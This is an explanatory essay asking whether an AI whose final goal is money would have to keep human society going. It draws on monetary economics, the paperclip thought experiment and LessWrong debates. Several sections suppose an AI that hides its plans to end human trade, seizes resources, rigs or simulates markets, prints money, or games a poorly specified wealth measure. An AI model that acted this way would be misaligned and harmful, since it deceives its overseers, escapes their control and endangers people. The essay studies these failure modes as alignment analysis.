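# Would an AI that maximises money have to preserve human society?

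## What gives money its value, and what is a money-maximising AI?

A money-maximising AI, or money-maximiser, is a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to have as much money or monetary wealth as possible. It belongs to a family of thought experiments about AI systems that pursue one simple aim with great skill and care about nothing else. The best known of these concerns an AI that makes paperclips. Unlike a paperclip, which remains a paperclip whatever anyone thinks of it, money partly consists in the behaviour of others, because a banknote buys nothing unless somebody will accept it.

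### What money is

Economists usually define money by what it does. It is a means of payment (textbooks say "medium of exchange"), which people accept because they plan to exchange it for something else. It is also a unit of account, in which shops and contracts state their prices, and a store of value, which lets people keep buying power from one year to the next. Cigarettes served as a means of payment in some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction by McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014), explains that even non-smokers would trade for cigarettes because they could later swap them for something they wanted.

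The three jobs depend on one another, so a currency that fails at one tends to fail at the others. Something that cost one mark in Germany in 1918 cost over 300 billion marks in 1923, and some Germans began to buy and sell in foreign currencies instead. People who had saved a thousand marks in 1918 still had a thousand marks in 1923, but could buy almost nothing with them.

Cigarettes used as money could also be smoked, but modern money has no second use. The Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1931, and the United States ended the dollar's convertibility in 1971. Since then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* (2018), the dominant money everywhere has been fiat money, which the state underwrites but will not redeem in any commodity. British banknotes still carry a promise to pay, which the Bank now honours with other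 banknotes rather than gold.

Most money is bank deposits, which made up 97% of the money the British public held at the end of 2013. A deposit is an IOU from a commercial bank, so it is an asset to its holder and a debt for the bank. When a bank makes a loan, it creates new money by crediting the borrower's account. The borrower can spend this money because shops trust the bank's IOU about as much as they trust cash. McLeay and colleagues point out that if everyone in an economy pooled all their assets and debts, the money would cancel out, leaving only things like land, houses and machinery.

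Philosophers disagree about what the holder of money has. Frank Hindriks argues in *The Social Ontology of Money* that electronic records only represent money, and that having money means having a kind of social power, including the power to buy. He disputes the theory of J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis, who take money to be an abstract position on a scale. They compare electronic records to chess notation, which records the state of a game but is not the game itself. On both accounts, the digits in a bank's computer stand for something else, which can be explained by what users of money prefer and what they expect of each other.

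### What keeps people accepting it

Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, does not need money because he eats what he gathers and hunts. Money becomes useful once there are other people to trade with, and each person then accepts it largely because they expect others to accept it too. McLeay and colleagues compare this with driving on the left, a convention that took hold in Britain once enough drivers were confident that most others would do the same. Such expectations reinforce themselves, but they can also all fail at once. In *Politics*, Aristotle reported the view that coin is a sham because it becomes worthless as soon as its users replace it with another commodity.

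Modern states support the convention. Governments collect taxes in their own currency, so everyone who owes tax needs some of it. Courts enforce debts contracted in it. (Legal tender status concerns the repayment of debts; in an ordinary sale, the two parties can agree on any means of payment.) The central bank makes its notes hard to forge and tries to keep inflation low and stable, while deposit insurance reassures savers that they can turn their bank deposits into cash. The philosopher Uskali Mäki argues that shared belief alone cannot explain money and that money exists only within a larger institutional structure, which includes property rights, a state that enforces them, markets and a banking system.

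There must also be something to buy. Midas, in the fable that Aristotle retells, had unlimited gold but nothing he could eat. People who hold banknotes have to believe that someone will eventually give up a real good or service for them. Some writers have suggested that AI could produce so much that money would lose its purpose. The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won't Make Money Obsolete* replies that land in Tokyo, a surgeon's time and electricity at peak hours would stay scarce however cheap other things became, so prices would still be needed. That seems right, as long as parties still compete for those things.

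It is less clear which of these supports money can do without. Cigarettes served as money in the camps without a tax collector or central bank, and some national currencies have kept circulating after the states that issued them collapsed. Money does seem to need others who will accept it and have something to give for it, but this leaves open whether they must be human.

### Goals, paperclips and money

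An agent pursues its final goal for its own sake, and its instrumental goals only because they help it reach the final one. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), John Danaher describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. For someone saving for a house, the house (or the life in it) is the final goal and the savings are instrumental.

Researchers often make this precise with a utility function, a rule *U* that gives each possible state of the world *s* a number. The agent considers every action *a* open to it, weights the number for each resulting state by the probability of that state, and takes the action with the largest total:

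Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*), summed over all states *s*.

Suppose *U* counts the agent's dollars. One trade is certain to gain $100, and another has a 50% chance of gaining $300 and otherwise gains nothing. The expected gains are $100 and $150, so the agent takes the second trade. Many people would prefer the certain $100 because their first hundred dollars matter more to them than their third, but this agent values every dollar equally. Saying that it "wants" money is shorthand for this pattern of choice and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

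The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent AI need not outgrow an aim as crude as maximising money. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction and at fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal. He adds that an agent has a reason to protect its final goal from change. An AI that wants money now can foresee that it would collect less if it later wanted something else. An agent may still have reason to change its final goals in some cases, such as when doing so would lead others to trust it to keep a bargain. It does not protect its instrumental goals in this way, and revises them whenever it learns something new.

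Danaher notes that Bostrom's claim is about an AI that designers *could* build, one with stable and overriding final goals. Real systems may not have such goals. The money-maximiser is also an idealisation, useful for working out what follows from the goal itself.

The paperclip maximiser works the same way. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which therefore converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into facilities for making them. Its utility function counts only paperclips, so it would make them with the matter and energy that people need, even though it bears people no ill will.

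A paperclip maximiser has a physical goal, because examining the objects is enough to find out how many paperclips there are. Imagine two worlds with the same banknotes in the same vaults and the same digits on the same servers. In one, shops are open and take payment. In the other, nobody has traded for a century. A paperclip maximiser would give both worlds the same score if they held the same number of paperclips. But the amount of money in them differs, on any understanding of money that includes being able to pay with it, because money in that sense is a relation between its holder and those who would accept it. It is therefore at least doubtful that wealth, unlike paperclips, could keep accumulating in an empty universe.

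The strength of the contrast depends on how the designers specified the goal. "Money" might mean a count of currency units, what those units would buy, or the market value of everything the AI owns. A goal that mentions only the units is close to a goal about paperclips. In a comment on Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Donald Hobson pictured an outcome similar to the paperclip one, in which superintelligent stock traders fill the universe with tiny molecular stock markets.

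### Money as a means and money as an end

People ask for profit all the time, but nobody is likely to ask an AI for as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip example was chosen partly because such a request is unlikely, according to the entry on the subject at LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion began.

They do so partly because profit is easy to measure. It serves as a proxy, a quantity that stands in for something harder to observe, as a daily step count might stand in for health. A firm's owners may care about many things, including its effect on the world, but the accounts include a profit figure every quarter and nothing comparable for the rest. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet study how to reward managers when profit is easier to measure than social impact. They show that a firm can benefit from appointing a manager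 who is biased towards impact, because it can then strongly reward profit without distorting how the manager divides resources. They study human managers, whereas an AI that cared only about the profit figure would have no such bias to balance those rewards.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described where that could lead in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He imagined corporations that grow ever more profitable on paper, while investors who try to do something with the profits are manipulated by their advisers into thinking they have had an impact. In this scenario, the proxy, profit, keeps rising after it has stopped tracking what people wanted it to track.

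Developers already give AI systems monetary targets. The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a trading competition for AI models. In the first season, each model had the "single goal" of maximising profit and loss, according to Nof1's October 2025 account, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. In later contests, which ThinkAdvisor covered in May 2026, eight leading models each received $10,000 per contest to trade American technology stocks for two weeks, and most lost money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that University of Hong Kong researchers have compared AI agents by their profits in live currency markets.

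None of these systems is a money-maximiser in the strict sense. A trading model receives its target as an instruction for the length of a contest, and the same model does unrelated tasks, such as writing poems, for other users. Years of training on profit would not guarantee an AI that wanted profit either. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped originate the paperclip example, has since said that he meant it to illustrate this kind of failure, in which the designers aim for one goal and the AI ends up with a different one internally. A money-maximiser is what a developer would get by training an AI to want money, if the training worked.

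Many AIs with other goals would also want money for a time. The LessWrong entry says that a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability might earn money to buy paperclips. Its utility function doesn't include money, which is useful to it only as a means of getting paperclips. Once the AI can seize steel and run the factories itself, it no longer needs money or has a reason to care whether human commerce continues. The same applies to an AI that wants money to cure diseases or win a war. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons for safety, because the agent may cooperate while that serves its goal and turn on people when something else serves it better.

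Some people want money as an end. Aristotle contrasted household management, which needs a limited amount of wealth, with money-making for its own sake, which has no limit because accumulation is the end. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, thought that money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people come to love it through its long association with what it buys, until the desire to possess it is often stronger than the desire to use it. In Mill's account, such people still want money as part of being happy, and have other desires that can compete with it. A money-maximiser has no competing desires, and would not give money up for a better tool because it does not value money as a tool.

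Money has value only while others accept it, so an AI that wanted money for its own sake seems to have a reason to keep them and their economy going. Is that reason real, and is it strong enough to make the AI preserve human society?

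## Why might such an AI have to keep human society going?

According to the self-limiting argument, a money-maximiser would preserve human society because its money would be worthless otherwise. If that is right, the AI would still have a reason to spare people however powerful it became, whereas a paperclip maximiser would stop having one once it was powerful enough.

### The argument in six lines

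1. The AI wants money that has value.
2. Money has value only while somebody accepts it.
3. Those who accept it are human beings and their institutions.
4. The AI foresees that its money would be worthless without them.
5. Keeping them going would cost the AI less than losing the value of its money.
6. Therefore the AI keeps human society going.

If the five premises are true, the conclusion follows, at least for an agent that reliably does whatever gives it the highest score. But all five premises can be challenged.

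Whether the AI wants *valuable* money depends on exactly what it maximises. Writers on AI were already disputing in 2008 what a goal of having dollars would mean. If the AI only counts currency units, or would be satisfied by a number in an account, it could lose every trading partner without losing anything it cares about.

It is much harder to deny that money needs acceptance. Even so, if its currency collapsed, an AI might switch to another one, or its goal might stop making sense. It is also unclear how much acceptance would matter if one AI owned almost everything and the people who would take its money had almost nothing left to sell.

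The argument looks weakest in claiming that money needs humans. Money may need only someone who accepts it, and that might be another AI.

It seems safe to assume that a very intelligent AI would foresee losing its sales if its customers died, since this takes little skill to predict. The assumption is less safe for weaker systems, which can depend on a market without having any model of that dependence. Researchers can observe whether today's profit-seeking agents protect the markets they trade in.

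The premise about cost compares two outcomes. Let *V* be the score that the AI expects if human society continues, *C* the cost of keeping it going (measured in the same units), and *W* the score it expects without human society. The AI keeps people if

*V* − *C* > *W*.

If money is worthless without people, *W* is zero, and the AI should pay any cost below *V* to keep society going, even an enormous one for food, land and energy. Cost threatens the argument mainly when *W* is well above zero, for instance because other AIs would accept the money. So the premise about cost depends heavily on the premise that only humans can give money its value.

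Standard economics is not much help in working out whether keeping people would be worth the cost. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* points out that the usual models are based on the assumption that everybody gains by taking part in a market, whereas a superintelligent AI could get what it wants through violence or persuasion. A money-maximiser could also use force, but it might keep its victims productive so that it could keep taking from them, like a "stationary bandit" who robs the same people year after year.

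The conclusion is also vague, because "human society" might mean eight billion people living much as they do now, or a few thousand who exchange goods under supervision. The smallest human economy that would be enough depends on how much trade the AI's money requires, and the premises include nothing about how well people live.

### Bread, tokens and the next generation

If people want only goods, it is hard to explain why they would give them up for money that has no other use. The economist Frank Hahn posed this problem in 1965, asking how money could have a positive value in a general model of the economy. Paul Samuelson had already given one well-known answer in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest with or without the social contrivance of money* (1958), which describes an economy of overlapping generations where each generation can accept money because it expects the next one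 to do the same. Samuelson was writing about saving and interest, so applying his model to an AI's money is new, but the model is still the best formal support for the claim that money's value today depends on who will be there to accept it later.

In a small example, the people of a town live for two periods, youth and old age, and 100 people are born in every period. Young people each bake ten loaves per period and old people bake none. Bread goes stale before the next period, but everyone wants to eat about the same amount in youth and old age.

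Without money, the young eat ten loaves and the old starve. Lending doesn't help, because an old person who borrowed bread would die before repaying it. The people who could feed today's young in old age have not been born yet, so the young can't bargain with them.

Now suppose each person in the first generation of old people gets one token, which is useless in itself. If the young believe that they can spend a token in old age, each of them will sell five loaves for a token, eat the other five, and buy five loaves with the token when old. Everybody now eats in both periods. As long as new people keep arriving, the same 100 tokens pass from hand to hand, and each stays worth five loaves.

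If the young people in this town expect the next generation to refuse the tokens, they will refuse them too, and the old will starve again. The model therefore shows that money can have value when there is always another generation to accept it, but not that it will. The next generation doesn't have to be human, but it does need bread and a reason to exchange it for a token.

### What a known last day does to money

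Suppose an AI announces that it will shut down the town's economy at the end of period 3, and everybody believes it. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be the number of loaves that a token buys in periods 1, 2 and 3.

The young in period 3 know that there will be no period 4 in which to spend a token, so they keep their bread and *v*₃ = 0. The young in period 2 can see that any token they accept will buy nothing when they are old, so they also keep their bread and *v*₂ = 0. The same reasoning applies in period 1, so *v*₁ = 0. The tokens are worthless from the start, two full periods before the AI does anything.

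Reasoning from the end of a problem to its beginning in this way is called backward induction. It gives the same result even if the last day is a thousand periods away, because whenever *v* is zero in one period, it must be zero in the period before. Cass and Shell made this argument in 1980 in defence of models with no final date. Experimenters who study fiat money in the laboratory face the same problem. In theory, if a game has a known last round, its tokens are worthless from the first, so experimenters have to design games without one.

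One reason to doubt this argument is that most people expect the world to end eventually, yet shops still take banknotes. *The Paradox of Fiat Money* (2011), a post on the economics blog *Uneasy Money*, reports that many people refused to accept the argument when Earl Thompson taught it to graduate students at UCLA, and that the post's author also resisted it for a long time.

But if the argument is right, it strengthens the case for self-limitation. An AI with a fortune in tokens would lose it as soon as its plan to end human trade became public and credible, even while trade continued.

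### Why a secret plan escapes the early penalty

The people in the town refuse tokens because they know the economy will stop. If the AI tells nobody, the young of periods 1, 2 and 3 still sell five loaves for a token, and the AI's holdings keep their full value until then.

Even suspicion may do little damage. Suppose people think that in every period there is a chance *q* that the economy, and everyone in it, will be gone before the next. They save for old age only to the extent that they expect to reach it. On a common assumption about preferences (logarithmic utility, on which each doubling of a person's bread is worth the same to them), a young person sells

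*s* = 10(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

loaves. With 100 tokens and 100 buyers, *s* is also the price of a token. If *q* is zero, the price is five loaves, as before. If *q* is 10%, it is about 4.7 loaves, and even at 50% it is still 3.3. A constant risk means that trade is practically certain to end some day, yet money keeps most of its value because nobody can say which generation will be the last to accept it.

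Economists have studied this exception in more general settings. Kovenock and de Vries (2002), in *Fiat Exchange in Finite Economies*, show that people may use fiat money in an economy with a limited number of trades if they don't know how close they are to the end. Posts tagged 'backward induction' on *Uneasy Money* similarly note that people more readily assume somebody else will always be there to accept their money when the timing of the last period is unclear.

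So the early penalty gives an AI much more reason to hide its plans, or at least their date, than to abandon them. This makes backward induction a poor safeguard against an AI that is good at deception, which is the kind people worry about.

A secretive AI's money still loses its value once the last people who accept it are gone. An AI that wanted money as a means could avoid this loss by first spending everything on steel, chips or whatever else it wanted. A money-maximiser has nothing else it would rather hold. If it wants valuable money, keeping its plan secret only postpones the loss, and it is hard to see why it would have such a plan at all. A hidden plan makes sense for an AI that wants money as a means, or for one whose idea of money doesn't require anybody to accept it.

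### Could something else hold up the value of money to the end?

If nobody will want a money token on the last day, nobody has a reason to accept one the day before, and the same reasoning carries back to the present. If somebody will want a token on the last day, for whatever reason, money need not lose its value in this way.

Kovenock and de Vries list several ways economists have supplied such a reason. Adam Smith suggested in 1776 that being able to pay taxes with money could give it value. Martin Shubik added a penalty for bankruptcy, which makes people want money to settle their debts. Others assumed that people like money itself, as a convenient way to represent its usefulness in trade. In the bread town, a tax of one token on every young person in period 3 would be enough to make them sell some bread for tokens, if they expected someone to enforce the tax.

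A promise to exchange money for goods can have a similar effect. In *Revisiting Speculative Hyperinflations*, Obstfeld and Rogoff return to their 1983 result about runaway inflation that is driven by people's expectations, without equally rapid growth in the supply of currency. If the government guarantees to redeem money for even a small fraction of its usual value, prices have a ceiling, and once people know this, the runaway inflation can't start. Their economy has no final period, but the same reasoning applies to one that does, because a warehouse that was sure to give a little bread for each token in period 3 would give people in period 2 some reason to accept tokens.

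The AI itself might want tokens on the last day. If it only counts them and doesn't care what they buy, it would give people bread for tokens until the end. People who knew this could safely accept tokens in every earlier period. An AI that wanted *valuable* tokens would not accept them on the last day, because it would know they were about to become worthless, so it could not support the currency in this way.

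In *Trading horizons and the value of money*, Camera and Vesely (2007) construct an economy where fiat money can have a role without any outside backing, even though everyone knows when trading will stop. In this economy, people's actions affect the productive resources available later. A known ending therefore usually makes money worthless in simple models, but it doesn't always do so. In all of these exceptions, somebody still has to accept the money, or enforce a tax or keep a promise that gives others a reason to accept it.

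### Paperclips that cost one cent

The clearest direct statement of the idea comes from a LessWrong discussion, in which the pseudonymous user Q Home proposed changing the classic paperclip thought experiment by telling the AI to "make paperclips that cost 1¢ (in human economy)". The AI could then no longer succeed by killing everyone, because that would destroy the economy and the price with it. The proposal probably dates from around September 2022, because Q Home said in the discussion that the idea needed its own post, and published *Can "Reward Economics" solve AI Alignment?* on 7 September.

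Q Home argued that an AI that maximises money would have to take account of a whole economic system instead of meeting a fixed condition. Q Home still expected such an AI to go wrong in some more convoluted way, but thought that outcomes in which an AI must leave people some freedom could be very bad and still differ in kind from everyone dying.

Gwern Branwen, who writes the website Gwern.net, thought that the proposal was easy to defeat. The AI would need a way to decide what costs one cent. If it used the price of the last sale, it could stop all further sales, and that price would stand forever. Destroying the market would make its work easier, because a glut of paperclips could no longer push the price down. The AI could then cover what used to be the Earth with paperclips that would have cost one cent.

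Branwen added a comic version in which two of the last survivors find one of the AI's sensors. They build a huge hollow paperclip that people can live in, and one sells it to the other for one cent in full view of the sensor. Then they trade an ordinary paperclip for a vanishingly small sum. Because the instruction never specified how many people an economy needs, the two have made a market and set new prices, and the AI presumably ought to start building homes.

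Q Home replied that the designers could require the price to hold on an *active* market. Branwen doubted that anyone could define one. Software already carries out much of the trading in shares, so trade between programs would presumably count, and the AI could create programs that traded with each other all day. Traders call it wash trading when the same party is on both sides of a sale. The AI could also write its market's rules to allow only trades that left the price unchanged.

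These objections don't all carry over to a money-maximiser. A frozen price would satisfy an AI that valued its holdings at the last recorded sale, but not one that wanted purchasing power, since it couldn't buy anything if nobody would sell at that price. More careful wording might deal with this objection. The trading programs are a bigger problem because they cast doubt on the assumption that only humans can accept money. If the programs have real goods to sell, it is hard to say what trade with them would lack.

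Q Home's main, more general answer was that an AI that could reason about systems of reward should be able to work out that taking complete control of its own is a hack, and cannot be what anyone asked for. Q Home wanted to separate solutions that are merely unexpected, some of which are very good, from those that make the request meaningless. Designers could then teach the AI one broad rule against fully controlling whatever rewards it, instead of explaining why monopoly or any other particular abuse is bad.

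That distinction moves the difficulty somewhere else. An AI can understand that its designers never meant it to rig the market and still rig it, because its utility function scores paperclips or money and gives no weight to what they meant. It would hold back only if it also cared about doing what they had asked. Designers who knew how to make an AI care about that would already have solved much of the problem and would have little need for the one-cent price.

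Branwen said that, without a lot more work, there was not even a conceptual difference between an AI that maximises money and the ordinary paperclip maximiser. Markets, evolution and several machine learning methods are so alike mathematically that researchers can describe one as another, and some have deliberately built AI systems as internal markets. Branwen saw no reason why such a system could not trade paperclips within itself and count as a market.

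Q Home answered that this confused how an AI thinks with what it is trying to achieve. An AI that works like a market internally is different from one that looks for markets in the world and studies their properties. That seems right, but an AI that needs a market in the world could still build one out of software, which would not need people.

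## What exactly would it be maximising?

The self-limiting argument assumes an AI that maximises money that has value. To build one, a designer has to replace the word "money" in its utility function with a quantity that a program can calculate. Several quantities could be used, and some of them would stay high even after every customer had died.

### Five ways to keep score

Suppose an AI in a small town holds 600 tokens and 40 mill shares, which last sold for 10 tokens each. Everyone else's wealth totals 1,000 tokens at market prices, a loaf of bread costs 2 tokens, and the AI earns 50 tokens a month more than it spends. The AI could be maximising any of at least five numbers.

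The simplest measure is nominal money, a count of units in a named currency. This gives a total of 600, which excludes the mill shares and doesn't depend on the price of bread.

Mark-to-market wealth is the value of everything the AI owns at the latest market price. If the AI holds 600 tokens and 40 shares that last traded at 10 tokens each, its wealth is 600 + (40 × 10) = 1,000 tokens, whether or not anyone would buy all 40 shares at that price.

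Purchasing power is the quantity of real goods that the AI's wealth could buy. Statisticians usually measure it with a basket of goods, but this example uses only bread. The AI could buy 500 loaves if it can sell its shares and buy the bread without moving either price.

The AI's share of all wealth is its own 1,000 tokens divided by the town's 2,000, or 50%.

Its profit per period is 50 tokens a month. This is the only one of the five that measures what comes in over time rather than what the AI has at a given moment.

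Suppose that everyone in the town disappears overnight while the computers keep running. The AI still has 600 tokens. Nobody has sold a mill share for less than 10 tokens, so the AI's mark-to-market wealth is still 1,000. If the missing people's property no longer counts as anyone's wealth, the AI's share of total wealth has doubled. Only its purchasing power and profit have collapsed.

| What the AI maximises | Score with people | Score without people | What must survive for the score to stay high |
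|---|---|---|---|
| Units of a named currency | 600 tokens | 600 tokens | The record of its tokens, and whatever the definition of a token mentions, such as an issuing bank |
| Mark-to-market wealth | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens, at the last recorded prices | A record of prices, or a live market if the prices have to be recent |
| Purchasing power | 500 loaves | 0 | Sellers who have goods and accept its money |
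| Share of all wealth | 50% | 100%, at the last recorded prices | Its own wealth and some way to value it |
| Profit per period | 50 tokens a month | 0 | Customers with money to spend in every period that counts |

So the self-limiting argument might work on two of these readings but fails on the other three, unless the designers add a requirement. For example, they could require mark-to-market prices to come from recent sales, which would stop the AI from relying on a frozen price, as in Branwen's objection to the one-cent paperclip. The AI would then need some kind of market, though the traders might all be programs.

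A goal of owning the largest possible share of all wealth looks the most dangerous for people. If an AI owned half the wealth in a town and a fire destroyed half of what everyone else owned, the AI's share would rise from 50% to 67% even though it had gained nothing. An AI with this goal has a direct motive to make others poorer. It may prefer taking their property to burning it, but both would raise its share, and once it owns everything it has no use for the previous owners.

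If the AI maximises profit, its reasons to preserve its customers depend on which periods count. An AI that maximises this quarter's profit has no reason to care whether its customers survive beyond it. If all future quarters count, it needs customers for as long as it runs, and those customers need money. Suppose the townspeople have 400 tokens between them. If the AI takes in 50 more than it pays out every month, they run out in eight months. The AI could put the tokens back into circulation by lending them or by buying land, which accountants don't treat as a cost, or somebody could issue new ones. A long-term profit goal therefore gives the AI a reason to keep its customers alive and solvent, as long as it has to sell to outsiders.

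Purchasing power seems closest to what people mean by wealth, but it is easy to specify badly. If the program calculates it by dividing the AI's tokens by the last published price of bread, the AI will still appear able to buy 500 loaves after the bakers are gone. To avoid this, the designers have to make the score depend on what sellers *would* hand over if the AI tried to spend. A program can't just read that off a ledger, because it depends on how people would behave.

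The numbers that are easiest to put into a utility function, such as an account balance or the latest value of a portfolio, are the ones an AI could maximise without people, which is a problem for the self-limiting argument.

### An argument about dollars, gold and oil

Yudkowsky raised this problem in *Magical Categories*, an August 2008 blog post criticising a proposal by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then make more intelligent machines value that happiness. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because no set of training pictures settles whether those count as smiles. His "magical categories" are simple words that a designer expects to specify all the behaviour they want from an AI.

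One commenter thought companies were far more likely to build early AIs to increase their own worth than to make people happy, and that the first goal would be easier to state: "A utility function measured in dollars seems fairly unambiguous."

A critic replied "Oy vey" and linked to Wikipedia's article on hyperinflation. In 1923, hyperinflation in Germany left savers with all their marks, but the marks could buy almost nothing.

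The defender of the dollar goal then changed the goal to wealth, meaning access to resources. Anyone who doesn't trust a country's currency can convert the total into gold, silver or barrels of oil. The defender said that wealth, unlike happiness, is easy to measure and hard to counterfeit.

The critic replied with two schemes. An AI that wanted dollars could take control of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and have it issue banknotes with face values too large to write out. No commercial activity could earn as much. If the AI's utility function defined dollars as whatever the Reserve issued, the AI would have to keep only as much of the Reserve as the definition required. An AI that wanted wealth convertible into oil could set up an oil bank and issue vouchers for vastly more barrels than the bank had. The critic added that some goods, such as Van Gogh's paintings, can't be replaced,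 so a basket that included them could stop working as a measure.

The defender objected that the market would not redeem vouchers like the oil bank's, so they would be worthless, and that everyone would realise this, including the AI. The defender said that AIs would try to prevent "counterfeit utility", a phrase borrowed from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

The critic replied that the oil bank would exchange any *particular* voucher for a barrel. If the utility function valued the vouchers one at a time, each could be valued at the market price of a barrel, even though the bank could never redeem them all. People already value the US gold reserves held in Fort Knox this way, multiplying the number of ounces by the market price of an ounce, although selling all of it would make the price plunge. The AI in this example would do well by a utility function that failed to pick out what its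 designers wanted, without tampering with its own score.

In the last round, the defender insisted that the goal was real access to resources rather than a number standing for it. The defender said the measure didn't have to be precise, because someone who ended up with slightly too much gold would still be a billionaire. The number of grams of gold the AI could buy would work pretty well, and a more careful designer could use a portfolio of chemical elements, space and energy, weighted by expected needs. The defender thought the idea that wealth can't usefully be measured wasn't worth discussing further.

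### Who was right?

If the AI counts units of a currency, the critic was right. Whoever controls the issuer can raise the count at will, and nobody has to accept the new units for them to count. This wouldn't have to cause hyperinflation. If the AI credited itself with an astronomical sum and never spent it, prices might hardly change. So this goal gives the AI no reason to protect the human economy, but it doesn't always give the AI a reason to wreck it.

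The critic also wins on mark-to-market wealth. Suppose the oil bank has one barrel and the AI holds ten million of its vouchers. If each voucher takes the price of a barrel, the AI has ten million barrels' worth of wealth and can collect one. (How much a large owner could really get by selling is a wider problem, which also affects honest fortunes.)

A partial fix, which neither of them mentioned, is to ask for wealth *net* of the AI's own debts. Like a bank deposit, a voucher is also its issuer's debt, so if the AI owns both the vouchers and the bank that issued them, an accountant would find that it has gained nothing. The same rule would cover a central bank that the AI owned outright. But the AI could get around it by controlling a bank that it doesn't own, for instance by hacking it or bribing its managers, so the fix depends on how well the accountant can find out who controls what.

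The defender had the better argument about purchasing power. If there is only one barrel of oil, ten million vouchers can buy only that barrel. An AI that maximises the oil it would receive if it tried to redeem all its vouchers therefore gains nothing by issuing more, and the critic's point about particular vouchers doesn't apply.

The defender then replaced purchasing power with access to the resources themselves, which undermines the self-limiting argument. An AI that wants gold, space and energy doesn't have to buy them. It can dig up the gold, or take it. This goal is no longer about money, and the AI is again a paperclip maximiser, except that it wants more kinds of things. Another commenter on the post made a similar point, saying that an AI that measured wealth in resources would cut down all the trees for lumber and turn the animals into oil, even if technology had advanced beyond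 the need for either. That commenter thought the designers could avoid this only with an AI that knew what people want at least as well as they do, in which case the designers could forget about wealth and ask for what people want.

The argument seems to work only if the AI's goal concerns exchange, meaning the goods that somebody would give up for its money, because only then does the AI need other parties. If the goal is only about tokens, the AI can print them, and if it is only about goods, the AI can seize them. The two commenters were debating whether a monetary goal is ambiguous, not whether it would protect anybody, but their discussion shows how easily a designer could specify a goal that covers only tokens or only goods.

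In another comment on the post, someone described dollars as tokens in a vast and partly consensual game, and argued that training an AI to understand them as more than data points would be about as hard as training it to assess human happiness. That may overstate the difficulty of understanding money, since today's language models can explain inflation well. The harder part, as with the one-cent paperclips, is making the AI care about the game and not just the tokens.

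The commenters said little about an AI's share of all wealth. As for profit, one of them sketched a market whose prices would guide public decisions, in which AI traders would only discover information and maximise their profit. The commenter didn't want to give AIs so much real spending power, and noted that they could only reinvest the profit anyway. The commenter suggested that the money might stop being something humans could spend and become "just tokens". A profit goal would then have the same weakness as a goal of counting units, because the profits could keep growing whatever happened to human buyers.

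### How much would it print?

Economists can measure the difference between wanting units of money and wanting purchasing power. They usually start with Phillip Cagan's 1956 study of hyperinflations, which looked at governments that paid their bills by printing money. Cagan defined hyperinflations as periods when prices rise by more than 50% a month, as Antipa recounts in a Banque de France blog post. The same calculations apply to an AI that controls the printing press.

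In the model, people hold less money when they expect prices to rise quickly, because money loses value in their pockets. Let π be the monthly rate of inflation, and let people's real balances be the purchasing power of all the money they hold. If real balances are 1 when prices are stable, then at inflation π they are

e^(−απ),

where α measures how strongly people react. With α = 5 months, each extra percentage point of monthly inflation makes people cut their real balances by about 5%.

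When inflation is steady, the quantity of money grows at the same rate as prices. The printer therefore issues new money equal to a fraction π of the existing stock each month, and the goods that it can buy with this new money are worth

πe^(−απ).

Printing faster raises π, so the printer takes a larger fraction of people's balances, but it also shrinks those balances. The slope of the printer's real revenue against π is (1 − απ)e^(−απ), which is zero when π = 1/α. With α = 5, real revenue is highest at 20% inflation a month.

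Suppose the people of a town hold money worth 1,000 loaves when prices are stable.

| Inflation per month | Loaves' worth of money people hold | Loaves the printer gains each month | Money in circulation after a year, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 779 | 39 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 368 | 74 | 11 times |
| 50% | 82 | 41 | 403 times |
| 100% | 7 | 7 | 163,000 times |

(These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 20% raises prices by about 22% over a month, and a rate of 100% multiplies them by 2.7.)

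An AI that maximised loaves would print at 20%. At 100%, it would get less than a tenth as many. An AI that maximised units would have no reason to stop at 100%, or even at a million per cent, because the last column has no peak.

An AI that held a lot of money but couldn't print more would want low inflation if its goal were purchasing power, much as human savers do. Inflation wouldn't matter to it if it only counted units of money.

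### Did governments stop at the peak?

If Cagan's model is right, a government that wants as many real goods as possible has a reason to limit how much money it prints. The governments he studied did not do so. Sargent's *The Demand for Money During Hyperinflations Under Rational Expectations* (1976) reprints Cagan's comparison of each country's average inflation rate with the rate that would have brought in the most revenue.

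| Episode | Revenue-maximising inflation per month, on Cagan's estimates | Actual average inflation per month |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 12% | 47% |
| Germany | 20% | 322% |
| Greece | 28% | 365% |
| Hungary, after the First World War | 12% | 46% |
| Hungary, after the Second World War | 32% | 19,800% |
| Poland | 54% | 81% |
| Russia | 39% | 57% |

In all seven cases, the government printed money faster than the model's optimal rate. In Germany, where the estimate is close to the example above, the actual rate was about sixteen times the optimal one.

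One explanation is that people take time to adjust. The model's peak applies to steady inflation that people have got used to. If a government keeps raising inflation, people always hold more money than they would if they had adjusted to the latest rate, and the government can take advantage of the delay. BSI Economics' *The dynamics of hyperinflation* describes this as the mechanism in Cagan's episodes. An AI could exploit the same delay, and might do it better than a finance ministry because it could predict how quickly people would react. It would gain extra goods for a while, but people would be learning to avoid the currency.

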